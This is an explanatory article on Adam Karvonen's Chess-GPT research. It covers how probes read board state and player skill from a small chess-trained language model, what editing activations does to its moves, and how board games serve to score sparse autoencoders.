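# Adam Karvonen's blog on Chess-GPT, board representations and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

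## What the blog covers and how Chess-GPT was trained

Chess-GPT is a small language model that Adam Karvonen, a machine learning researcher, trained only on the written records of chess games. Its only task is to predict the next character of a record. It never receives the rules of chess or a list of where the pieces are. On his personal blog, Karvonen reports what he found when he looked inside the model to see whether it works out the board position anyway, and explains how a researcher could tell.

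The question is part of an older dispute about language models. Some researchers think these systems learn surface statistics, meaning long lists of correlations between words. Others think they build an internal model of the process that produced the text. This is hard to settle using ordinary prose, because nobody can write down exactly what a model should have represented after reading a paragraph. Chess is easier to test because a short program can replay the moves and list what is on every square.

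### The posts and the papers

Karvonen had programmed machine tools and industrial robots, finished a computer science degree in 2023, and was a research engineer at the software firm Galois when he spent a Christmas break on chess. The resulting post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, went up on 3 January 2024. It describes how he trained the model and first tried to read the board state from it. In a second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, published on 20 March 2024, he altered the model's internal state to see whether its moves changed to match, an experiment he had not had time for in January. He then combined the two posts in a paper for the Conference on Language Modeling, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Some figures differ between the blog and the paper, partly because he reran several tests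 on larger samples. For example, the first post used 100 games against a chess engine, and the paper used 1,000.

In April 2024 Karvonen joined MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, where he worked under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. His third post on this research, *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* (11 June 2024), introduces a type of network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts without labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues then used the chess model to evaluate sparse autoencoders in a NeurIPS paper, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Its companion post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, is on the discussion forum LessWrong and not on the blog. The papers are on the preprint server arXiv, including *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), the successor project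 on ordinary language models. The blog has since covered other subjects, including language models and machining in Karvonen's *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025).

### Game records, ratings and transformers

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the usual text format for chess games. A record might open "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which means that White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White then moves a knight (N) to f3. PGN gives the square a piece moves to but normally omits the square it left, so a reader has to track the earlier moves to know which knight went to f3, or whether any knight could have.

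Chess-GPT reads such a string one character at a time and computes a probability for each character that could come next. After "2.N", the next character is normally a letter from a to h, naming a column of the board, and a good prediction depends on where White's knights are. This is a reason to expect the model to represent something like a board internally, even though it isn't explicitly trained to.

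Elo ratings measure playing strength relative to opponents. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 about 76%. Ratings from different pools of players are not exactly comparable. Karvonen notes that ratings on Lichess, the free chess site whose archive he used, appear to be higher than those on other sites, perhaps by a few hundred points.

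The model is a transformer, like GPT-4 and most other language models. It turns each character into a vector (here a list of 512 numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier characters, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes the result. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. The numbers in it are among the model's activations, the values a network computes internally while it processes an input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next character.

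A linear probe tests what those numbers contain. The researcher runs the model over many games, saves the activations at one layer and labels each set with a fact about the position, such as the piece on f3. The probe learns 512 weights for each possible answer. To classify a new position, it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A linear probe has little capacity to reconstruct the board from traces of the moves, as a more powerful probe might, so its success suggests that the model has already computed the answer and holds it in a simple form. Because some squares are easy to guess (most corners hold a rook early in the game), researchers also run the probe on an untrained network with random weights and compare the results.

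### The question left by Othello-GPT

Karvonen took this approach from work on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play begins.

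Li and colleagues trained it on two kinds of data. The synthetic set held 20 million games of legal but random moves. The championship set drew on two online archives of human play, one with 132,921 games and the other with 7,605. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on human games. They then used a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, to read the board from inside the model. Its lowest error rates were 1.7% of squares for the random-game version and 9.4% for the human-game version. An untrained network gave an error rate of about 25%, so the human-game model did represent some of the board, though much less accurately than the random-game model. Linear probes failed on both versions, with error rates that never fell below 20%.

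The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. Li and colleagues had labelled each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same random-game model but labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

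Suppose a direction in the 512-dimensional space stands for "this disc belongs to the player to move". It marks black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's. This would explain why the old labels hid the board so well, since a linear probe trained on every move to find black discs has fixed weights and can't detect a signal that reverses each turn. A nonlinear probe can, and Nanda guessed that it did so by combining two simpler facts, whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine".

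In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello finding from one small model to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on the game and found that all seven learn the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99% in a test that uses no labelled positions.

None of this work dealt with the human games, since Nanda and colleagues had also studied the random-game model. In January 2024 Karvonen considered the weak results on human play a major caveat, because most of what people want language models to learn has no equivalent of a uniformly random game. He wrote, "We cannot, for example, generate code by uniformly sampling from a code tree." He hypothesized that the human-game model had seen too little data. Chess was well suited to testing this because billions of recorded games are available online.

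### Data and training

There was another motive, which belongs to its time. In 2023 people discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text model from OpenAI, could play chess at around 1800 Elo, and Karvonen found it "almost magical" that a model could learn this from text off the internet. (OpenAI had by then confirmed that the training data of its larger GPT-4 included a collection of games by players rated above 1800, which takes away some of the magic.)

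Karvonen assembled two datasets. The first contained 5 million games in which Stockfish, a leading chess engine, played White at 3200 Elo against versions of itself set between 1300 and 3200. He hoped that superhuman play would be better training data than human games. The second contained 16 million human games downloaded from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello archives. He trained separate models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

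He originally planned to fine-tune an existing open model such as LLaMA 7B. That quickly proved too expensive, so he trained small models from scratch on rented RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, using nanoGPT, a compact codebase by Andrej Karpathy. The post is unclear about the models' sizes, because a sentence about the 50-million-parameter model comes right before praise for "a model with only 8 layers". The paper makes clear how many layers each model has. The two models below were both trained on the Lichess games and differ only in depth.

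| Layers | Parameters | Training time | Legal moves | Score against Stockfish level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 million | 72 hours on one RTX 3090 | 99.6% | 46% |
| 16 | 50 million | 38 hours on four RTX 3090s | 99.8% | 64% |

The vocabulary has 32 characters, enough to write any PGN string. A standard tokenizer, which splits text into common chunks, has 50,257 entries. Storing 512 numbers for each entry would have added about 25 million parameters, doubling the smaller model. This would have had little benefit. Karvonen found that OpenAI's tokenizer averages only slightly more than one character per chunk on PGN.

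He also made every training batch begin with a semicolon and "1.", the start of a new game. The moves then fully determine where the pieces are, which they wouldn't if the text began mid-game. Karvonen did train one model on blocks cut from arbitrary points, and it still learned to play, though its 1,024-character window was long enough to usually include the start of a later game.

Each model processed about 60 billion characters during training. The Lichess set contains 6.5 billion, so training went over the same games roughly nine times.

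The design is a loose test of the hypothesis that the Othello model had too little data. Karvonen changed the game, the notation and the length of training as well as the amount of data, and he did not train a Chess-GPT on 130,000 games to see whether it would do as badly as the Othello model. A good board representation in Chess-GPT would show that a model can learn one from human games, but not that the Othello model did badly because it had too little data.

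### How well it plays, and how Karvonen measured it

According to the post, the 50-million-parameter model reached about 1300 Elo within a day of training, and one model that Karvonen trained for a few more days reached 1500. These ratings are based on games against Stockfish, not human opponents. Stockfish's developers rate its weakest setting, level 0, at 1320 Elo, but they measured that with 120 seconds of thinking time per move. That was impractical over thousands of games, so Karvonen allowed a tenth of a second. To see how much this weakened the engine, he had the fast version play 1,000 games against each of three copies. It scored 51% against a copy with the same tenth of a second, and 45% against both the one-second and ten-second copies. Extra time therefore hardly matters at this level, and 1300 is a fair estimate of the fast version's rating. Using that estimate, the Elo formula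 converts the larger model's 64% score in the paper to a rating of about 1400, which is between the two figures in the post.

Karvonen's original chart of results showed oddly many draws against Stockfish levels 5 to 9, which he traced to an error in his own code. The model's 1,024-character window has room for about 180 moves, counting both sides, and the code recorded any game still in progress at that point as a draw. He then had Stockfish evaluate the final positions of those games and awarded a win to whichever side was ahead by more than 100 centipawns (a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn). Stockfish had won 77% of them, and Chess-GPT had wrongly received half a point for each of those losses. According to Karvonen, the correction didn't change the Elo estimate, but the first chart had made the model look much better than it was at holding off strong opponents.

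Chess-GPT's moves are legal 99.8% of the time, a figure that includes moves some 80 turns into a game. That is striking for a system that nobody taught the rules, but if errors fell at random, a player who makes 40 moves a game at that rate would still try an illegal one in about one game out of thirteen.

A model could in principle achieve this by reciting games from its training data, which was plausible after nine passes over the data. Karvonen had the whole training set, so he searched it for a random sample of 100 games that Chess-GPT had played. By the tenth turn (20 moves, counting both sides), none of them matched a game in the training set.

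This rules out the possibility that the model was reciting whole games. Li and colleagues had run a harder test on Othello-GPT. They retrained it on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its rate of illegal predictions was still only 0.02%. Karvonen did not run an equivalent test for chess. A new game can also consist of familiar fragments, which a model might continue from memorized patterns without representing the board. Counting legal moves or novel games cannot rule this out, so he needed the probes.

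## Testing whether Chess-GPT tracks the board and the players' skill

### Reading the board

Training a probe requires a definite board state, which doesn't exist halfway through a move such as "Nf3". Karvonen therefore read the model's activations only immediately before a move, using the full stop after the move number for White's moves and the preceding space for Black's.

He trained a separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Every probe sorts its square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen writes the probe as

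P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of 512 activations at one layer, W is a table of 512 × 13 weights for one square, and softmax turns the 13 totals into probabilities that add up to one. For the paper he trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all of them absent from the language model's own training data. He did the same with networks whose weights were random.

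| Network | Squares correct (blog) | Squares correct (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2% | not included |
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 70.8% | 75.0% |

The random networks do so well because so many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's "bishop" predictions that are right with the share of real bishops it finds (1 is perfect). Karvonen's probes scored about 0.82 on empty squares but only about 0.48 on bishops when the networks had random weights. They scored at least 0.97 on every kind of piece with the trained models. When Karvonen and colleagues later left out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares, the probe's F1 score fell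 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Other chess models show a bigger gap. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained their own transformer on Karvonen's Lichess games. Their probe got 97.0% of all squares right, but only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that it predicted held one. However, they probed the model's last layer, while Karvonen's board probes were most accurate at a somewhat earlier layer.

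Karvonen also trained a single set of probes on both players' moves, with the labels "white" and "black". These classified only 86% of squares correctly. The labels "mine" and "yours" work better, as Nanda and colleagues had found with Othello. At the full stops it is always White's turn to move, so "mine" always means White. Karvonen guesses that the model learns one "program" for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

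Probe accuracy on the board state peaks at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and at layer 12 of the 16-layer model. This is later than one might expect, because the deeper model could also have worked out the board by layer 6 and used the remaining layers to choose a move. Karvonen took the delay as a sign that the network computes many things in parallel.

### From squares to whole boards

One reader of the first post objected that getting 99.2% of squares right is consistent with getting only half of all boards right. This is arithmetically correct, because an error rate of 0.8% over 64 squares averages 0.51 wrong squares per board. The share of perfect boards would be lowest, at 49%, if no board had more than one error. If errors were independent, the share would be 0.992^64, or about 60%.

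Errors probably cluster, which would raise the share of perfect boards further. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square usually gets both that square and the knight's actual square wrong. If every faulty board had at least two errors, at least 74% of boards would be perfect.

Karvonen gives accuracy only by square, so these are only bounds. Small changes in accuracy also shift them a lot. At the paper's best figure of 99.6%, at least 74% of boards must be perfect, even if no board has more than one error. At the 98.0% given in the blog for the smaller model, the average is 1.28 errors per board, so every board could contain at least one.

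Even so, the Stockfish-trained model made legal moves 99.7% of the time, far more often than its probe is guaranteed to get the whole board right. Some of the wrong squares may be the probe's errors rather than the model's, and others may not affect the next move.

### Reading the players' skill

Human games, unlike random ones, vary with the skill of the players, so Karvonen expected a model to predict moves better if it estimated that skill. He first trained a probe to predict White's Elo from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but the same probe on a random network was off by only 215, because most of the games fall in a band less than 400 points wide and a guess near the middle is usually close.

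He then left out players with ratings in the middle and used the probe to distinguish players rated below 1516 from those rated above 2029. It was right 89% of the time with Chess-GPT and 66% with a random network. (Another version of the post has the same accuracies but cut-offs of 1550 and 2050. The paper also uses those cut-offs, with accuracies of 90.5% and 69.3%.) Karvonen acknowledged that the probe might be detecting something that only correlates with skill.

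Unlike the board, skill is easiest to read at the final layer. Karvonen hypothesized that the model computes possible moves and the players' skill in parallel, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it outputs.

### Removing a piece

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In an extreme case, a probe can get 71% of squares right from a random network that never makes a legal move. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen therefore changed the model's activations to see whether its moves changed too.

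Karvonen first found the model's most likely move, for example the white pawn from c2 to c3, and chose that piece to delete. Deleting a random piece would have left most of the model's moves legal anyway. He removed the pawn from a copy of the real board. Then he multiplied the probe's 512 weights for "white pawn on c2" by a scale factor and subtracted the result from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Finally, he sampled five moves from the model's probabilities and checked whether they were legal on the board without the pawn.

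Across 5,000 positions, the intervention raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the edited board from 40.5% to 92.0%, and the smaller model's from 41.0% to 90.4%. The rates without the intervention are well above zero because the model sometimes moves a different piece.

Stopping the model from moving that one pawn would account for most of the gain, but the subtraction also affected where other pieces could go. The share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. Since 92.0% were legal on the edited board, at least 6.6% of moves were legal only there. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to c2, which would be impossible with the pawn still there.

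The effect of the edit depended on the layer. When Karvonen changed one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, the rate of legal moves rose from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth, then fell to 42.5% at the last, almost the same as with no edit. This makes sense if the middle layers use the board to choose a move, because the choice would mostly be made by the last layer.

If the scale factor is too small, the model makes the same illegal moves as before, and if it is too large, the model produces random characters. The 92.0% comes from using one fixed scale for all positions. When Karvonen tried a range of scales on each position to find one that worked, he reached about 98%. He treats this as an upper bound because he picked each scale after seeing the result.

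He also tried to calculate the scale in advance. If A is the activation vector, V the vector to subtract and P the probe's weights for the piece, then the probe's score after the edit is (A − sV) · P. Setting this equal to a target t gives

s = (A · P − t) / (V · P)

With a target of −10, this did one or two percentage points worse than the fixed scale.

The method is also crude in that the probe's map of the other white pawns became blurred after Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn. This may be because the pawns' directions share parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found that Othello-GPT's directions for individual squares can be built from a common set of parts: a vector for the square, a vector for the colour and a matrix that combines them. If chess models work similarly, subtracting one pawn's direction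 could easily disturb the others.

Any large enough change to a model's activations might alter its moves, whatever the direction of the change. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using their own chess model trained on 94 million Lichess games. Subtracting a piece's probe vector raised the total probability the model assigned to legal moves on the edited board from 41.0% to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe vector.

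They also edited several squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, their model assigned 75.8% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. They shifted the activations as if Black had played e5 instead, which blocks the e4 pawn. The model then assigned 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn.

A random vector is a fairly weak control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) uses a stronger one in a study of pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Shifting a chess transformer's activations along the "pin" direction changed its evaluation of positions, but tests that included a placebo direction for a broader concept made it less clear what the change meant. A similar test for Chess-GPT might subtract the vector for a different piece on the same square.

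### Games that start with random moves

When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the larger model's score against Stockfish level 0 fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. One possible explanation is that the model had learned common patterns and played badly without them. Karvonen offered another, that players who reach such a position are probably weak, so a good predictor of the next character should play weak moves. The skill probe's results were consistent with his explanation, as it classified 99.4% of the random openings as games by low-rated players.

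To test it further, Karvonen made a "high minus low" skill vector and added it to the activations throughout the game. One way to compute the vector was to subtract the skill probe's weights for "low" from its weights for "high". Averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones worked slightly better. The table shows the results over 5,000 games per setting.

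| Model and opening | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random openings, the vector restored about half of what each model had lost. It did much less in normal games. Karvonen suggests there was little room for improvement there, because the average rating in the training games was 1690, already above the model's level.

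A reader wondered whether 20 random moves push any two players towards an even score. If so, the best possible result might be near 50%, and 43.2% would be close to a full recovery. Karvonen checked by having Stockfish level 2 play White against level 0. Level 2 scored 81.2% both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, with an uncertainty of about one point, so random openings don't generally wipe out a stronger player's advantage. With level 15 against level 9, the stronger side's score rose from 65.5% to 72.8%. The stronger side always had White, which may be a bigger advantage in a random position.

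Karvonen couldn't tell whether the other half of the loss remained because his vector was too crude to recover it or because the model was worse in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity's experiments point to the second explanation, at least in part. They wrote an opponent that always plays legally but picks the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. It succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end of the game. Against their ordinary next-move model trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, it succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that began with moves from the training data, 67% of games that began with 20 random moves, and 86% of those that began with 60. Imitating a weak player is a poor explanation for this, since the training games contain only legal moves.

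### One board or many local rules

In 2024, researchers including Karvonen studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. They found evidence that it uses many independent decision rules, each dealing with a small part of the board, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei (2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN computes the position.

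A model that relies on a patchwork of local rules should fail in situations those rules don't cover, and some models do. Yuan and Søgaard asked their Othello models for two moves in a row. One version of Mistral, trained on human games, had an error rate of 3.3% for a single move and 25.4% for two. Independent errors at the single-move rate would give only about 6.5%. A model that updated its board properly after its own first move should not get so much worse.

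Even the Othello model trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this probability rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They trained probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish types of violation, such as playing on an occupied square or failing to trap an opposing disc. They have not yet tested whether changing the directions the probes found would make the model break or follow the rules.

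The evidence hardest to reconcile with a coherent board comes from Balogh and Jelasity. They wrote a second opponent that chooses moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible. If the model relied on the board the probe reads, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves, but it was sometimes less effective at causing them than letting the model choose both sides' moves. In the ordinary Lichess model, only 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the probed board. For the other 81%, the probed board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal, but the model still played it.

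They conclude that in most of their models the probed board has no causal effect on the next move. I think their choice of layer limits this conclusion.

Their probes read the last layer, but Karvonen's edits worked in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the last. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) similarly found that Othello models used the board causally only in certain layers and at certain points in the game. The board at the last layer may be left over from computation in earlier layers. The illegal moves still show that the models don't apply the rules reliably, whatever board they represent.

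Local rules and a shared board are also compatible. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't replay a long game one move at a time, and many small rules working in parallel may be close to the best it can do. Those rules can still produce a well-organized result. Lee and colleagues could recover the separate probes for each square from their common set of parts, which would be surprising if the squares were unrelated. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the probe directions for neighbouring Othello squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the grid of the board.

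A more direct test is whether a model treats the same position alike when different moves lead to it. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which the Othello model trained on championship games failed this test. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another. Davis and colleagues got a more encouraging result in chess. Different move orders that led to the same board produced more similar activations than unrelated games did, and the difference grew from about half a standard deviation in the early layers to more than five in some of the deepest. But they used only positions that appeared at least ten times in their sample. Most of these are probably openings, where the games also have similar lengths and share many moves.

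## Scoring sparse autoencoders against a known board

A linear probe needs labels, so it can only find what a researcher has thought to look for. That is good enough for chess pieces, but nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary language model has learned. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such concepts without labels. In 2024 Karvonen turned to evaluating whether SAEs work.

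### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons in a neural network are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In an explainer on his blog, Karvonen mentions one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons.

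An SAE is a small second network that tries to undo this. It takes the activations from one place in the model, such as the 512 numbers in Chess-GPT's residual stream after layer 6, and rebuilds them from a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero. Leaving out some constant terms, the calculation is

f = ReLU(W_enc · x)

x̂ = W_dec · f

The encoder matrix, W_enc, turns the 512 activations x into 4,096 or 8,192 numbers (the two sizes in the chess work). ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, which gives f, the list of feature strengths. The decoder, W_dec, holds a 512-number vector for each feature. It multiplies each vector by its feature's strength and adds the results to give x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x.

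With more features than inputs, the network could simply copy x and tell nobody anything. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths, and a larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features at the cost of a worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors. (Anyone copying the sample code in the explainer should know that it averages the error over a batch but sums the penalty, so the penalty gets stronger as the batch grows.)

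The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people, and Karvonen describes interpretable features as a side effect of sparsity and accurate reconstruction. When they appear, researchers can use them to change the model's behavior. For example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and adding that feature's decoder vector to the activations made Claude mention the bridge in every response.

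### Why use a board game

Researchers usually compare SAEs using two numbers. L0 is the average number of active features per input. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_original − H_0)

Here H is the model's prediction error, and H_0 is the error when zeros replace the activations. If the error is 1.0 normally, 1.2 with the SAE and 5.0 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss.

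Neither number measures whether the features are meaningful. As Karvonen points out, an infinitely wide SAE could recover all of the loss with an L0 of 1 and still be useless. Researchers therefore look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether they have something in common, which is slow and noisy. When crowd workers rated the features of Google DeepMind's Gated SAE, the results were not statistically significant. Checking features automatically is also hard in ordinary language. A program that searches for the word "lead" can't easily tell the metal from the verb.

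Board games avoid this problem. Karvonen says in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that he wanted to know how to compare SAEs, and how much of the model's board state they capture. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and a similar number on the random-game Othello-GPT. They defined board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties for piece locations (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check, has a pinned piece or can capture en passant.

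### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues treat each feature as a classifier in both metrics. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and they try fractions from 0 to 0.9.

Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the property is true. Recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score, already used for the probes, combines them:

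F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage measures whether the SAE has a single feature for each property. It is the F1 score of the best feature for each property, averaged over all the properties. A score of 1 would mean that every property has a perfect feature of its own.

Board reconstruction measures whether the features together are enough to rebuild the position. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to label each feature with every property it predicts with at least 95% precision. They then fill in the board for positions in another 1,000 games, using the labels of the active features. The score is the F1 of the resulting board, excluding empty squares, averaged over positions.

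Coverage and reconstruction can score the same features differently. Suppose a property is true in 100 positions, and the best feature for it fires 60 times, 57 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.95, its recall 0.57 and its F1 0.71. This F1 pulls coverage down, but the feature is precise enough for reconstruction, where other features can fill the gaps. If a second feature fires 45 times, with two mistakes, and catches exactly the 43 positions that the first one missed, together they find all 100 with five false alarms. Their combined F1 is 0.98, but coverage still uses the 0.71 from the best single feature.

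Karvonen's post shows how one real feature, number 172, behaves. When it is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3, and above 20% of its maximum strength the chance is 100%. The chance of a black bishop on g4 is 79% when the feature is active at all and 98% above half its maximum strength. The knight and bishop are often on these squares together, and one reader wondered whether the feature tracks an opening.

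The sparsity penalty favors such combinations because one feature for two pieces that often appear together can incur a smaller penalty than two separate features. Karvonen also expected them because studies show that chess experts remember realistic positions well but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that people also store the board as patterns.

### What the SAEs scored

The table shows the best score that Karvonen and colleagues obtained on each metric for piece locations, so the coverage and reconstruction figures may come from different SAEs.

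| Game and metric | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs were trained without labels, so it is impressive that most of the board can be rebuilt from their features. The random-weight scores show that the result depends on what the models learned. However, an appendix to the same paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.

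The Othello coverage figures also need correcting. When Cao and colleagues reused the scoring method in 2026, they noticed that it ignores blank squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and state, so a third of the properties always score zero and coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the original scores came from the same calculation, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 raises the SAE score from 0.52 to about 0.78 and puts the random-weight score at about 0.41. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation. Corrected this way, the gap between SAE and probe in Othello is less than half the size shown in the table.

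Pieces on their starting squares can distort the scores far more. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that only detects "this is move 3" correctly predicts dozens of piece locations. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with an SAE trained on the first layer of Chess-GPT, where probes find very little information about the board. The SAE scored 0.52 on reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. The scores in the table exclude those pieces.

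Some of the strategic properties have the same problem. SAEs reached a reconstruction score of 0.97 for "the player to move has a queen", but SAEs on the random-weight model reached 0.95, presumably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. For "the player to move could give check", the best coverage was 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the random one. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 if the property were true in 35% of positions, so a middling F1 for a common property may be meaningless. The en passant result is more convincing because the property is rare and its coverage was 0.90 on the trained model and 0.06 on the random one.

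### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also wanted to use the metrics to improve SAEs. The standard L1 penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, but it penalizes their strength. This pushes the SAE to underestimate strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Penalizing the number directly doesn't work with ordinary training, because a tiny change in a feature's strength usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't indicate which way to adjust it.

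Their method, p-annealing, moves gradually from one penalty towards the other. The penalty becomes

λ · Σ f_i^p

and p falls during training from 1 to 0.2. At p = 1 this is the usual L1 penalty, and one feature with a strength of 4 costs as much as four features with a strength of 1. At p = 0.2 the single feature costs about 1.3 and the four still cost 4, so the SAE gains by using fewer, stronger features.

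Starting with a low p would make training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. They therefore kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps and then lowered it steadily. Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they kept adjusting λ to hold the penalty on recent batches roughly constant.

They compared p-annealed SAEs with Gated SAEs, which reduce shrinkage by calculating separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation each time they run. Both methods beat the standard SAE on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, and were hard to distinguish on those measures. In his post, Karvonen reports that the p-annealed SAEs usually did best on the board metrics. The paper describes their coverage as comparable to that of Gated SAEs in one place but reports clear improvements in another. Some Gated SAEs also recovered more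 of the loss.

SAEs with 8,192 features looked no better than those with 4,096 on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered, but they scored higher on the board metrics, coverage and reconstruction. Part of the gain in coverage could be due to chance, because the best of twice as many features is likely to score higher even if the features are no better overall. The gain in reconstruction is harder to explain this way, because reconstruction tests the features' labels on new games.

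Cao and colleagues found an even larger difference among eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT. They chose SAEs with similar sparsity, between 184 and 260 active features, and the reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

Other researchers have since adopted the approach. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses chess properties and coverage to evaluate a different kind of model. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates players of different strengths. It selects SAEs partly by how well their best features match 93 labelled chess concepts, because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether an SAE has captured anything about chess.

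### Do SAEs miss part of the board?

Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs don't capture everything the model represents, but the scores alone don't establish this. A probe is trained on labels for the exact property it will be tested on, and it can combine all 512 activations. The reconstruction rule uses only features with at least 95% precision and doesn't weigh them against each other, so the features might contain information about the board that the rule can't recover.

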